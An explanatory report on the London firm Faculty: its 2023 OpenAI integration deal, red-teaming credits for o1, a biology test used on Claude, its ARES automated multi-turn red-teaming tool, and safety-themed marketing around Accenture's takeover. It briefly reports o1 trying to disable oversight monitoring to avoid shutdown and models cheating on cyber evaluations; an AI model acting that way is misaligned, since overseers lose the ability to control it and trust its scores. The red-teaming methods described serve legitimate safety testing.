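# Faculty AI's partnerships with and red-teaming for OpenAI and other frontier AI labs

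## What did Faculty agree to do for OpenAI in 2023?

Faculty is a London company that builds AI systems for other organisations. Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes founded it in 2014 as the Advanced Skills Initiative, a fellowship programme for PhD graduates, and it traded as ASI Data Science before becoming Faculty. Warner is still chief executive. The company works for both businesses and public bodies. ADS Group's *Faculty Science Ltd*, an undated profile from the trade body for British aerospace and defence firms, lists the military's Strategic Command and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among Faculty's clients. Critics have raised conflict-of-interest concerns about some of its government and political work. The consulting firm Accenture bought Faculty in 2026.

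Faculty also works with frontier labs, the companies that develop frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Few businesses can put a frontier model to use without help, so labs rely on integration partners, firms that help customers choose and adapt a lab's models and connect them to the customers' own systems.

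Labs also need red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output or behave dangerously so that the lab can find and measure the weakness. Red-teaming partly tests the model's safeguards, the trained refusals and filters meant to stop it from helping with harm. A lab usually describes this testing in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a model. Testing by an outside organisation is called third-party evaluation.

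Faculty's March 2023 agreement with OpenAI was about integration, and nothing in the announcement concerns testing models on OpenAI's behalf. Faculty has also done red-teaming, which OpenAI credited in the system card for o1, a 2024 model. Faculty's marketing tends not to distinguish between the two kinds of work. In a company profile on the site of Constellation Research, an analyst firm, Faculty wrote that it works with OpenAI and Anthropic "to ensure their latest models are safe, human-led and explainable".

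### The announcement of 13 March 2023

Faculty (2023) announced that OpenAI had asked it to help clients deploy OpenAI's technologies, such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, "safely and responsibly". It described itself as OpenAI's "first technical system integrations partner and only European partner". Zack Kass, who ran the commercial side of OpenAI, said OpenAI had picked Faculty because the company understood the technology and had the experience to deploy it safely.

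That "first" is a narrow claim, because twenty days earlier Bain & Company (2023) had announced a "global services alliance" with OpenAI, with Coca-Cola as its first client and an approving quote from the same Zack Kass. Bain is best known for advice on strategy, but it too promised to help clients implement OpenAI's tools, and it had a practice of more than 500 data scientists, engineers and other specialists whose services included building machine-learning applications. A European business that wanted help with ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 could presumably have gone to either firm. The word "technical" distinguishes Faculty from Bain, and "European" is best read as describing where Faculty was based, since Bain also had clients in Europe.

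Faculty summed up its role in three verbs: evaluate, optimise and integrate. It later explained them to customers in *Open AI's First Integration Partner for the UK & EU*, an undated page that was still on its website in January 2026.

Faculty's evaluation work would help the publisher decide "if, how and when" to use the technology. This involves trying the model safely on sample work and ranking the possible uses, and could show that summaries are a poor place to start.

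Faculty would optimise a model by training and fine-tuning it to the publisher's needs. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a customer's own examples, which here might be a few thousand articles paired with good summaries. It is unclear how much of this Faculty could do at the start, because OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to fine-tuning only in August 2023. Until then, adapting that model would have meant working on the instructions and material that the publisher fed into it.

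To integrate, Faculty would connect the model to the publisher's own software, so that a draft summary appears where the editors already work.

Faculty sold all this alongside its own product, Frontier, whose name is unrelated to the term "frontier model". The partnership therefore gave Faculty a second thing to sell to anyone who asked about ChatGPT.

Faculty's evaluations for customers test whether a model does a particular job well enough to be worth paying for. In AI safety, "evaluate" means something else. A red team evaluating a frontier model tests whether it could, for example, give real help to someone planning a biological attack, and the lab uses the result to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model that summarizes medical papers flawlessly might still comply with a dangerous request about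 the same papers.

As part of its customer work, Faculty promised to help businesses "mitigate risks, bias or harmful use". Its partner page lists hallucination (a model's invented facts), biased results, misinformation and breaches of data privacy. A business could run into or cause these problems through ordinary use of the product. They matter a good deal to a hospital or a publisher, but experience with them does not show that Faculty has tested for severe dangers.

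### The four customers

When it announced the partnership, Faculty said it was "already helping" NHS England, Elastik, WebMD and Pharmanovia to use OpenAI's tools. Information Age's trade-press report, *OpenAI and Faculty partner to open generative AI use cases*, described the NHS, Elastik and WebMD projects as still "being explored". Only Elastik's project is known to have become a working product.

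The NHS England project appears to have the fullest public record. Jonathan Pearson, a lead data scientist at NHS England, said in Faculty's announcement that the two organisations had used an OpenAI model to create synthetic doctors' notes and study privacy risks. NHS England's *Building a Tool to Assess the Privacy Risk of Text Data* describes a ten-week project that closely matches his account. It attributes the work to an "external commission" without naming the contractor, so the link to Faculty is likely but unconfirmed.

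Doctors' free-text notes are valuable for research but hard to share, because an unusual combination of details can identify a patient even after names and dates are removed. The project team used Synthea, a program that generates fictional patients and their structured medical records, and had GPT-3.5 turn those records into readable notes. Other software extracted the identifying details from the notes. A statistical tool then estimated how unique each record was, as a measure of how easily someone could re-identify the patient, and a further analysis showed which details contributed most to the risk. The team intended to run these steps on a dataset before and after anonymisation to measure how far the risk had dropped.

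This was a limited trial. NHS England recorded that the team had tested only the first of three levels of identifiers and that key components depended on commercial products. It then replaced some parts, including OpenAI's model, in an extended version of the project, also called *Building a Tool to Assess the Privacy Risk of Text Data*. This version used Llama 2, which NHS England could run on its own machines, but NHS England still described the code as a proof of concept for demonstration only. It also rebuilt the tool because the original project had fixed its choice of technologies early on, according to *Advancing Privacy Fingerprint (PrivFp) using modern generative methods*, its advertisement for a PhD internship on the tool.

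The successor did produce some published results. In NHS England's *Experiment 1.0*, two newer Llama models wrote notes for 954 invented patients. On a scale where 1.0 means that a record is unique, every record scored at least 0.998. After the team simulated a fairly thorough anonymisation, the lowest score fell only to 0.950. That might be a worrying finding about anonymisation, but it is hard to rely on because the software often extracted the words "NHS Number" instead of the number itself. The results show little about Faculty's contribution, except that NHS England thought the concept worth continuing. In a separate project, NHS England (2026) still used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to write synthetic hospital notes for testing clinical AI tools.

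Elastik sells software that helps schools spot gaps in their pupils' learning. Its chief executive said in March 2023 that Faculty was integrating OpenAI's models into its "real-time writing tools". The eventual product marks essays by 10- and 11-year-olds. According to Faculty's *Freeing up teachers' time with automated essay grading*, more than 600 schools in Britain and Australia use the product, which can mark 1,000 essays in under ten minutes and saves teachers up to 15 hours of grading a week. Faculty says the product uses a language model trained on more than 3,000 teacher-marked essays and a separate model that assigns the scores. Teachers can change a mark they disagree with.

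That case study does not mention OpenAI. Faculty names Amazon's cloud services in some detail but does not identify the language model, so it is unclear whether the finished product runs on the technology promoted in the 2023 announcement. Faculty also gives no measure of accuracy, such as how often the software and a teacher give the same mark. It did measure accuracy in a separate project for the Department for Education, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The *Use cases for generative AI in education technical report* on that project includes counts of the writing errors that a GPT-based tool detected correctly and incorrectly.

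WebMD, the American health-information publisher, wanted summaries of medical information for its editors. Pharmanovia, a pharmaceutical company, wanted to help doctors and its own staff understand complex medical information quickly. Faculty quoted a WebMD executive who was excited to "evaluate the potential of and optimise" the technology, and a Pharmanovia executive who said that Faculty was helping the company evaluate OpenAI's models. Both statements describe trials. No later results for either have surfaced, so the trials may have failed, lapsed, or led to something that the companies kept private.

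### The terms that stayed private

Faculty's announcement contains no figures and almost no terms, so even who paid whom is unclear. Customers may have paid Faculty for consulting and OpenAI for use of its models, with no money passing between the two companies. Or OpenAI may have paid Faculty a fee or a commission on the business Faculty brought in, or given it a discount. The announcement is consistent with each of these arrangements, which would give Faculty different stakes in OpenAI's sales.

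It is almost as unclear whether OpenAI promised Faculty exclusivity. "Only European partner" could describe a contractual promise or just the situation on 13 March 2023. Any such promise had ended by September 2025, when OpenAI had another partner in London. Faculty gave no end date for the agreement and did not say whether it could recommend a competitor's model when that suited the customer better. That last point matters particularly for "evaluate", since a customer paying for advice on whether to use a product would want to know the adviser's ties to its maker.

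### From only partner to one of many

OpenAI soon gave other companies similar roles. In August 2023 it named Scale, an American AI data company, a "preferred partner" for fine-tuning, a large part of what Faculty meant by "optimise". Scale had already fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for Brex, a financial-services firm. Bain's role also grew. CDO Magazine's *Bain & Co. Expands Partnership with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the consultancy would now sell OpenAI's tools, including ChatGPT, to its clients.

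By September 2025 at the latest, Faculty was no longer OpenAI's only UK partner. That month, the London consultancy Mesh-AI called itself "one of OpenAI's UK Services Partners" in a press release, *Powering the Next Wave of Enterprise Innovation*, wording that implies there were others. In December, OpenAI (2025) announced that Accenture would equip tens of thousands of its staff with ChatGPT Enterprise. Two months later, OpenAI signed multi-year partnerships with Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey and Capgemini, according to Research Live's *OpenAI teams up with consulting giants to expand enterprise AI*.

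In June 2026 OpenAI turned these arrangements into a formal programme, the Partner Network, which has three tiers (Select, Advanced and Elite). OpenAI put $150 million into the network and aimed to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year (OpenAI, 2026). Partners move up the tiers based on sales performance, technical capability, joint selling with OpenAI and deployment experience, so selling OpenAI's products is an explicit part of the role for members of this network. This isn't evidence of what Faculty agreed to in 2023, when such arrangements were much smaller and less formal.

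Firms now apply to join OpenAI's partner network by describing their skills and customers to the company. CRN's *OpenAI Seeks 'Both Large And Small' Partners* reports that an OpenAI executive promised small firms as much of a place in the network as large ones. In August 2026, Rivulo (2026), a London company that automates back-office work, announced that it had become a Select Partner.

Faculty's undated ADS Group profile still describes it as "OpenAI's only Technical Partner", which is now well out of date. The partner page on Faculty's own website describes it as the "first integration partner for the UK & EU", which will stay true even if OpenAI adds more partners.

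It is unclear whether Faculty is still a partner in its own right. Channel Dive did not name it among the inaugural members (Accenture, Bain, BCG, Eliza, McKinsey and PwC), and OpenAI did not mention it when launching the network, but neither list was complete. It is also unconfirmed whether Faculty has a current entry in OpenAI's *Partner Locator*, the network's public directory. Accenture's ownership of Faculty would not rule out a separate entry, since Accenture's US government arm has its own in the Elite tier, OpenAI's *Accenture Federal Services*.

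## What is publicly known about Faculty's red-teaming of frontier models?

Less is publicly known about Faculty's red-teaming than about its work for OpenAI's customers. OpenAI credited Faculty with red-teaming two models in 2024 but did not say what Faculty tested or found. Faculty also seems to have built a biology test that Anthropic has used on its Claude models. Faculty's most detailed account of its red-teaming describes an experiment on two Chinese models, which it published to introduce its own testing tool.

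### Two credits from OpenAI

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, eighteen months after Faculty became its integration partner. The model was an early version of o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *o1 system card* for that version credits Faculty, METR, Apollo Research, Haize Labs and Gray Swan AI as red-teaming organisations. When the full o1 followed in December, OpenAI (2024) credited the same five organisations and Virtue AI.

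The red teams had access to o1-preview from early August to mid-September, and to o1 from October to early December. OpenAI gave them several versions of each model, with safety measures at different stages of completion, and asked them to do an open-ended search for risks in their own fields. OpenAI later added a note to the web edition of the o1 card to specify that the red-teaming covered a near-final version of the model rather than the released one. It judged that the results still applied because the later changes were small.

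OpenAI reported specific findings about o1 from three of the six organisations. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, gave o1 a goal and made it appear that someone was monitoring the model and would shut it down for pursuing that goal. In 5% of cases, o1 tried to disable the monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI, found that o1 did about as well on a set of computer tasks as people who had two hours for each attempt. Gray Swan ran a contest to get past the model's safeguards. About 6% of attempts to obtain harmful text succeeded, compared with roughly 3.5% for the older GPT-4o.

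OpenAI attributed no findings to Faculty for either model in its chapters on external red-teaming. It attributed none to Haize Labs or Virtue AI either, so little can be inferred about Faculty from the omission.

Some of the findings that OpenAI left unattributed could be Faculty's. Partner organisations used automated methods to turn requests that o1-preview had refused into ones it would answer, and the model resisted 44% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller o1-mini. People with expertise in international security also wrote prompts about planning real-world attacks. According to OpenAI, both models either refused the prompts that the red team rated most severe or gave answers too weak to help an attacker. Faculty might have worked on either project, but so might the other organisations. OpenAI also reported on chemistry and biology, but it credited that work to "external scientists",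 who were probably the individual experts it thanked separately.

For the full o1, OpenAI listed deceptive behaviour, the ability to do AI research, cybersecurity and violations of its content policy as the areas its red teams covered. The list no longer included natural sciences or attack planning. If Faculty worked on biological misuse, which is now a speciality of its safety team, that work doesn't clearly fit any of the listed areas.

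OpenAI credited organisations other than Faculty in several system cards from 2025. The *o3 mini system card* names only Gray Swan as a red-teaming organisation, and the *deep research system card* names only Lysios LLC. METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs carried out the third-party assessments in the *o3 and o4 mini system card*.

These credits may be incomplete, however. In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI describes a red-teaming campaign on biological risk that took about a thousand hours, but the description doesn't name the red-teamers. They flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI used these to test a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, and the monitor missed four. It is unclear whether Faculty took part in this campaign or tested any of OpenAI's later models.

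OpenAI's publication policy partly explains why so little is known. *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that OpenAI regularly publishes summaries of outside assessments in its system cards, and that it supports assessors who want to publish more once their work has been reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo and METR both published full reports on o1, but no such report by Faculty has surfaced. Faculty may have agreed to keep its findings private, or it may have done work that doesn't lead to a report, such as writing prompts that OpenAI then ran itself.

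OpenAI also states in both cards that taking part in the testing does not mean endorsing its policies or its plans to release the model.

### Faculty's account of its testing

In an undated testimonial on Faculty's website, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI asks teams it trusts, "like Faculty", to help it "assert" that its models will meet the safety standards OpenAI has set. This is good evidence that Faculty did safety work for OpenAI and that OpenAI valued it. Altman does not say which models Faculty tested, for what dangers, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. He also describes testing against OpenAI's own standards, which is a narrower job than judging whether those standards are high enough.

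Faculty says it works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cybersecurity and child safety, and that its clients are both labs and national safety institutes. Thomas Clarke, who leads its AI safety and security work, joined in 2023 from the British civil service, where he led forecasting and planning teams at the UK Health Security Agency during the pandemic. His company biography says he carries out third-party evaluations and helps frontier labs deploy their latest models safely, but it doesn't name any of the labs.

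The institutes include the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests frontier models. The scope and results of Faculty's work for it are unconfirmed. The institute and its American counterpart both tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their evaluations out of the o1 system card, so anything Faculty found on the institute's behalf would be missing from the card too.

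### A biology test for Claude

Anthropic chose Faculty in September 2026 to lead an evaluation from inside the company, but the two seem to have worked together earlier. The evidence is one line in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The line lists "short-horizon computational biology tasks", followed by Faculty's name in brackets. Computational biology uses software to analyse biological data, such as genetic sequences.

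The tasks belong to a group of tests for "ASL-4", a level on Anthropic's scale of AI risks and the protections they require. These tests measure whether a model could substantially speed up advanced biological research of the kind a state might do. Elsewhere in the same list, the name in brackets is the test's developer, such as FutureHouse for a benchmark of laboratory skills. So Faculty probably built the tasks, and Anthropic could then run them on successive models without Faculty's help.

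Anthropic has published results on tasks of this name. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes them among ten kinds of test for biological danger. After weighing the tests together, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower ASL-3 level, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. The tasks are also listed in the contents of Anthropic's cards for other models.

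This is the closest thing to a published Faculty result on a leading lab's model, but Anthropic took the measurement, using a test that Faculty probably designed. The test's fixed set of tasks measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards hold. Faculty has no known published red-teaming findings on any Claude or OpenAI model.

### How ARES works

Faculty has been much more open about its methods. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) introduced the Automated Red Teaming Emulation System (ARES), which Faculty developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Faculty built ARES for biological threats but says the tool is easy to adapt to other dangers.

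Clarke begins by distinguishing single-turn from multi-turn testing. In a single-turn test, the tester sends the model one dangerous request and scores the answer, often against a fixed list of criteria. This makes it easy to compare models, but a real attacker would probably not stop after one message, and a model may recognise a request that looks like a test and answer more cautiously than usual. In a multi-turn test, the tester continues the conversation and adapts to each answer, for example by asking for more detail or trying a different approach after a refusal. ARES is a tool for multi-turn testing.

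Human experts are good at red-teaming because they can follow up on an unexpected answer and tell whether a technical claim is correct. But Clarke thinks manual red-teaming has three limits.

- **Time.** An expert may have as little as ten hours to explore a whole field of misuse. Good questions take thought, and some lines of inquiry lead nowhere.
- **Coverage.** Two experts who start with the same question can soon be discussing quite different things. They may explore some dangers in depth and never touch others.
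- **Reproducibility.** If every conversation takes its own course, it is hard to compare two models, or two versions of one model. Experts also tend to hold each conversation only once, although a model can answer the same question differently on another try.

Automated tests with fixed questions avoid most of these problems, but Clarke argues that they can underestimate what a model would give away to someone who persists. ARES is an attempt to automate the conversation itself. An expert begins by entering a topic, such as one area of biosecurity, and four components then work in a loop:

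1. The **probe generator** writes a varied batch of opening questions on the topic.
2. The **conversation simulator** plays the part of a red-teamer. It puts each question to the model under test and continues the conversation up to a length that the expert has set.
3. The **rater** scores each conversation on criteria that include how willing the model was to help, how accurate, detailed and actionable its answers were, and how much harm they could do. It explains its scores and cites the passages they rest on.
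4. The **orchestrator** coordinates the other three and sends the scores back to the probe generator, which uses the questions that led to the riskiest conversations as a guide for the next batch.

The expert can then sort the conversations by score, hide the dull ones and continue any of them by hand from any point. Clarke presents this as the main benefit, since the software's broad search lets the expert focus on the conversations worth exploring in depth. ARES also stores the questions, settings and scores of each run, which should make it easier to repeat a test on another model.

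The loop depends heavily on the rater. If the rater scores a confident but wrong answer as dangerous, the generator will write more questions like the one that produced it. Clarke says the feedback encourages ARES to explore neighbouring or neglected areas, but a search that rewards high scores could instead keep returning to the same weak spot. Faculty does not yet have a direct measure of how much of a topic ARES has covered. Clarke lists this as an open problem, along with whether the feedback reliably improves the questions.

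### What the experiment found

Faculty tested the effect of ARES in an experiment with seven biologists from SecureBio. They red-teamed two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which anyone can download and run. Each biologist used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another. Faculty counterbalanced the order of the sessions so that practice or tiredness would not consistently favour one method.

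With the chat window, the biologists held a median of five conversations per session, although some ran to 50 messages. With ARES, they generated hundreds across their sessions, at 40 per run, which is eight times the manual median. A tool that writes the conversations itself is almost certain to produce more of them, so the more interesting question is whether the extra conversations were useful.

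Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all of the increases were statistically significant. The clearest result was for willingness, which rose significantly for both models. The biologists saw more cases in which a model went along with a hazardous aim. Clarke does not give the scores or say how large the increases were.

A model's willingness to answer hazardous questions is also only part of the danger. A model that answers readily but gets the biology wrong has weak safeguards, but may be of little use to an attacker. The accuracy and detail of its answers are more direct signs of how useful it would be. Several participants said that ARES turned up more detailed and actionable answers, which is encouraging for Faculty, but this was their impression and not a measurement.

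A higher score might also reflect more searching rather than a more dangerous model. If a model gives a hazardous answer in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the same model with a *p* of 2%, an expert who holds five conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing one, while a tool that runs 200 has about a 98% chance.

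For a lab that wants to find weaknesses before release, this is a good reason to search more, since real attackers collectively make many attempts. It matters more when someone compares scores, because a model that Faculty tested with ARES could look worse than an equally safe model that another team tested by hand. Clarke writes that Faculty needs to make sure higher scores reflect real exposure to risk and not differences in the set-up.

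Seven participants are too few to support firm conclusions, and Clarke says readers should interpret the numbers with caution. The participants came from SecureBio, which had helped develop the tool. They were well qualified to judge the answers, but may have been more sympathetic to ARES than outside biologists would have been. Even so, they found manual conversation better for creative work and for questions that needed subtle judgement, and their trust in the automated scores was mixed.

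The mixed trust is a practical problem because ARES saves time only if the rater reliably picks out the conversations worth reading. An expert with ten hours to review 200 conversations has three minutes for each. Faculty proposes having experts score a set of conversations, then adjusting the rater until it agrees with them more closely.

### Who paid, and which models Faculty tested

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for ARES. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, in 2023 and financed the fund together with philanthropic donors. Labs whose models Faculty has been involved in testing therefore indirectly paid for part of its most detailed public work on red-teaming. The experiment compared two testing methods, not the funders' models with their competitors', so the funders had no obvious stake in the result.

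Faculty did not report results for any OpenAI or Anthropic model. It may have chosen open-weight models partly because a tester can run them and publish the results without the developer's permission. But the choice limits what the experiment can show about the models Faculty's best-known clients sell. Clarke says it is also an open question whether ARES would work as well on strongly safeguarded models. If a model refuses nearly everything, the rater has few high-scoring conversations to send back, and the probe generator has little to learn from.

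## How have Faculty and Accenture used safety work to win business?

Clarke ends his article on ARES with a link to an enquiry form for people who want to use the tool. Faculty typically publicises its safety work this way, telling readers what it has done for frontier labs and then offering to help with their own AI. Consultancies routinely advertise their best-known clients, and most of Faculty's claims have some basis. But Faculty uses the word "safety" both for its work for the labs and for what it sells to everyone else, and Accenture has made claims about Faculty's work that no amount of testing could justify.

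### Three meanings of "safety"

In the two companies' publicity, "safety" can mean reliable deployment, misuse testing or public assurance. Faculty's business customers want reliable deployment, meaning an AI system that does its job without causing them trouble. Misuse testing is the red-teaming for severe dangers that Faculty does for labs. Public assurance means telling people that a model is safe enough to rely on.

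Reliable deployment, misuse testing and public assurance each need different evidence. A customer who wants reliable deployment would look for error rates from systems like its own. A reader judging misuse testing would need to know which model Faculty tested, how, and what it found. Public assurance needs the most evidence, including results for the released version of the model and an agreed limit on how much danger is acceptable.

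The main claims come from Faculty's partner page, its home page, its sales page *AI Safety & Governance*, its job advertisement *Technical Director of AI Safety*, and Accenture's description of Faculty in announcing the takeover. BusinessCloud (2026) repeated that description.

| Claim | Who made it, and to whom | Meaning of "safety" | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leading the charge in ethical AI integration and deployment" | Faculty, to businesses interested in ChatGPT | Reliable deployment | Four named customers, one with a known working product |
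| Faculty is a "natural and wonderful partner" that contributes to red-teaming | Altman, to visitors to Faculty's home page | Misuse testing | OpenAI's credits for o1-preview and o1, without findings |
| "Your AI models, in the safest hands" | Faculty, to organisations that use AI | Reliable deployment | A testimonial about misuse testing |
| Faculty's work has "been featured in OpenAI's system card for o1" | Faculty, to job applicants | Misuse testing | True, but OpenAI only lists Faculty's name |
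| Faculty helps to "test and assure" new models before release | Faculty, to job applicants | Misuse testing and public assurance | The o1 credits for testing; nothing for assurance |
| Faculty works with OpenAI and Anthropic "to ensure that AI models are safe" | Accenture, to clients, investors and the press | Public assurance | None that could support "ensure" |

### The sales pages

On the partner page, Faculty offers to help businesses optimise a support team, personalise marketing and generate content. "Leading the charge" implies a comparison with other integration partners, but Faculty doesn't make one. Faculty also offers to "mitigate" the risks of language models, then immediately tells customers that they can "avoid" hallucination and data breaches with its Frontier product. Mitigation is plausible, since a system that checks answers against a company's own documents should invent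 fewer facts. Avoiding hallucination altogether is a much stronger claim, and Faculty gives no error rates to support either.

Altman's testimonial on Faculty's home page is about a different service, red-teaming. He thanks Faculty for this work, which he says "will ultimately help us ensure" that OpenAI's models benefit humanity. The wording is fairly modest, though Altman was praising a company that helped to sell OpenAI's products. Faculty still displayed the testimonial in August 2026, five months after the takeover.

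On its AI safety sales page, Faculty appears to have merged two separate remarks by Altman into a single quotation and cut the sentence that mentions red-teaming. Both remarks are in *OpenAI*, a chapter of Faculty's promotional book *Ten Lessons From Ten Years of Applied AI*. In one, Altman calls safe foundation models "absolutely paramount" and Faculty a natural partner "on this work". In the other, he mentions OpenAI's red-teaming programme and then talks about asking trusted teams for help.

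The edit is small, but it matters because the quotation appears on a sales page that warns about biased outputs, leaks of sensitive data, and the damage these could do to a business's reputation and profits. A bank manager who read the page could easily conclude that Altman was vouching for Faculty's ability to make the bank's chatbot reliable, when he was talking about tests of OpenAI's own models.

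The book chapter connects the two services more openly. It begins with Intelligence Rising, a million-dollar wargame about AI that Faculty ran in July 2024 with the Tony Blair Institute and some philanthropists. The players included the retired US general Stan McChrystal and Mark Sedwill, a former British national security adviser. Faculty then says it is "one of the first ports of call" when a lab needs to test its newest model, and gives o1 as the example. It describes some of its methods, including randomised trials that compare what bad actors could do with and without AI. By the end of the chapter, Faculty is selling Frontier as a way for businesses to control the models they use.

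Faculty links its work for labs to the needs of businesses by arguing that "safety is contextual". It points out that a lab won't stop a company's customer-service chatbot from being rude, offering ruinous discounts or giving unauthorised financial advice. This is right, and a good reason for a business to do its own testing. Faculty adds that the techniques it has used with OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute are also available to businesses. Some of these, such as testing a system before launch and filtering its answers, are useful to businesses too, but the results of the lab tests don't carry over. A retailer can't learn from a test of o1 for biological misuse whether its own chatbot will offer ruinous discounts.

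Faculty also sells safety services to the public sector. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, its listing on the British government's digital marketplace, offers risk assessments, training and red-teaming for £700 to £3,000 a day. The listed benefits include greater "stakeholder trust" and protection of an organisation's reputation. Buyers can reasonably want both, but these benefits depend on what other people believe about a system as well as on how it behaves.

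### The job advertisements

Faculty also uses its safety record to recruit. In an advertisement from about 2024 for a junior role, *Associate*, Faculty says that its "expertise and safety credentials" led OpenAI to make it a partner in 2023. Many readers of an advertisement for an AI safety job would take that to mean red-teaming, but the reason OpenAI gave at the time was about deployment. Altman's remark that Faculty has long cared about safety suggests that its wider interest may have helped, but OpenAI did not publicly credit Faculty with any red-teaming until 18 months later.

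Faculty is more specific in the advertisement for a technical director, which it wrote after Accenture announced the takeover. It names OpenAI and Anthropic as clients for "third-party red teaming, technical testing and other AI safety services". Other evidence that Faculty worked for Anthropic before September 2026 is thin. Faculty also says it helped set up the AI Security Institute and did technical work that "catalysed" the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but gives no details of either.

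Faculty expects the people who lead its safety work to bring in more of it. It advertised for a *Senior Manager (AI Safety)* to oversee evaluations and red-teaming and also "shape the commercial delivery" of its safety projects in the UK. The manager would write proposals to win new work, and should understand consulting well enough to focus immediately on "account growth". A copy of the advertisement is dated 7 March 2026, nine days before the takeover went through. The technical director would work with commercial teams to match research spending to "strategic growth and client needs".

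These duties are ordinary at a consultancy, where senior staff usually both run projects and sell them. But in misuse testing, they mean the manager who oversees a test of a lab's model may also be responsible for winning the lab's next contract.

The safety team belongs to a unit that also serves national security clients. In a more recent advertisement for a junior role, *Associate (AI Safety)*, Faculty says the unit works with governments and technology companies to make AI "safe for all". But the associate would spend much of the job helping to build custom AI tools for clients, so even the safety team does a good deal of deployment work.

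### Accenture buys Faculty

Accenture had worked with Faculty since December 2023, and on 6 January 2026 it announced that it had agreed to buy the company. Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Accenture's effort to recast itself as a leader in AI. *Accenture earnings preview* (Jain, 2025) reports that Accenture's bookings for generative AI work grew from $300 million in 2023 to $5.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, and that analysts expected $9.3 billion in 2026.

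Accenture also needed people who could do the work. It had cut 11,000 staff in three months of 2025, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, had warned of more cuts if employees didn't retrain for AI. City AM's *Accenture bets on British AI talent with Faculty buy* described the takeover as "even more about people than products". Accenture wanted the products too, and was already working with Faculty to help the drug company Novartis use Frontier to plan clinical trials.

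Neither company disclosed the price. BusinessCloud put it at more than $1 billion because two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri, said the deal had made Faculty a "unicorn", a start-up worth at least that much. Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) credits the Financial Times with reporting their statement. The investors had good reason to present the sale as a success, and Accenture has not confirmed the figure.

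If the figure is about right, Accenture paid roughly 18 times Faculty's annual revenue. Faculty's revenue rose 29% to £41.7 million in the year to March 2025, and it made a pre-tax loss of £3.8 million. The published figures don't list revenue from safety work separately, so it is hard to tell what that work contributed to the price.

Safety work probably wasn't the main attraction of the deal. Faculty (2026) introduced the deal on its website by describing its applied AI skills and its simulation and optimisation software, which would help Accenture's clients rebuild their business processes with "safe and secure AI solutions". Safety here means reliable deployment. IT Brief New Zealand gave the misuse work more weight and noted that Accenture would bring Faculty's experience of advising AI labs into its global consulting business.

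Accenture completed the takeover on 16 March, and more than 400 Faculty staff joined the company. Warner became its chief technology officer and a member of its global management committee. Few companies would earn more than Accenture from widespread AI adoption, and Sweet said in UKTN's *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition* that the company would now "lead in the safe, widespread adoption of AI".

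### Why red-teaming cannot ensure safety

Accenture's statement that Faculty works with labs "to ensure that AI models are safe" could just describe the aim of the work. Faculty's book chapter describes that aim more carefully, as making models "as safe as they can be". Taken literally, "ensure" implies that a model is safe once Faculty has tested it, but red-teaming cannot show that a model is safe.

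Testers need only one dangerous answer to prove that a model has a weakness, but they cannot rule out weaknesses however many harmless answers they see. Under the earlier formula for ARES, if they see no dangerous answers in *n* independent conversations, they can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which is 0.3% after 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a million similar conversations would still produce 3,000 dangerous answers. Real attackers could get dangerous answers more often, because they can share whatever works.

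In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI's Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that red-teaming alone "is not a panacea". The results can go out of date because developers keep changing a model after the test. As models learn more, testers also need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is. At an event OpenAI hosted, Lama Ahmad, the paper's first author, described red-teaming as a way to measure risks over time rather than a definitive solution.

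The measurements can also mislead. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut to the right answer, its score may not reflect the skill the test was meant to measure.

After testers find a fault, the lab still has to decide whether it is serious, repair it, check that the repair works and, if it doesn't, hold back the model. Ahmad and colleagues argue that red-teaming needs to be combined with risk thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the dangers that testers find. A contractor like Faculty can supply the findings, but it can't make a lab act on them. Anthropic rightly accepts this responsibility in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), writing, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

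### The case for the marketing

Good red-teamers are scarce and expensive. A grant like the one for ARES can fund a project, but a company needs steady income from contracts to keep a permanent team. Faculty was losing money before the takeover. Afterwards, it planned to hire a larger safety team and start a research programme, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty would be unlikely to raise that much money without publicising its safety work.

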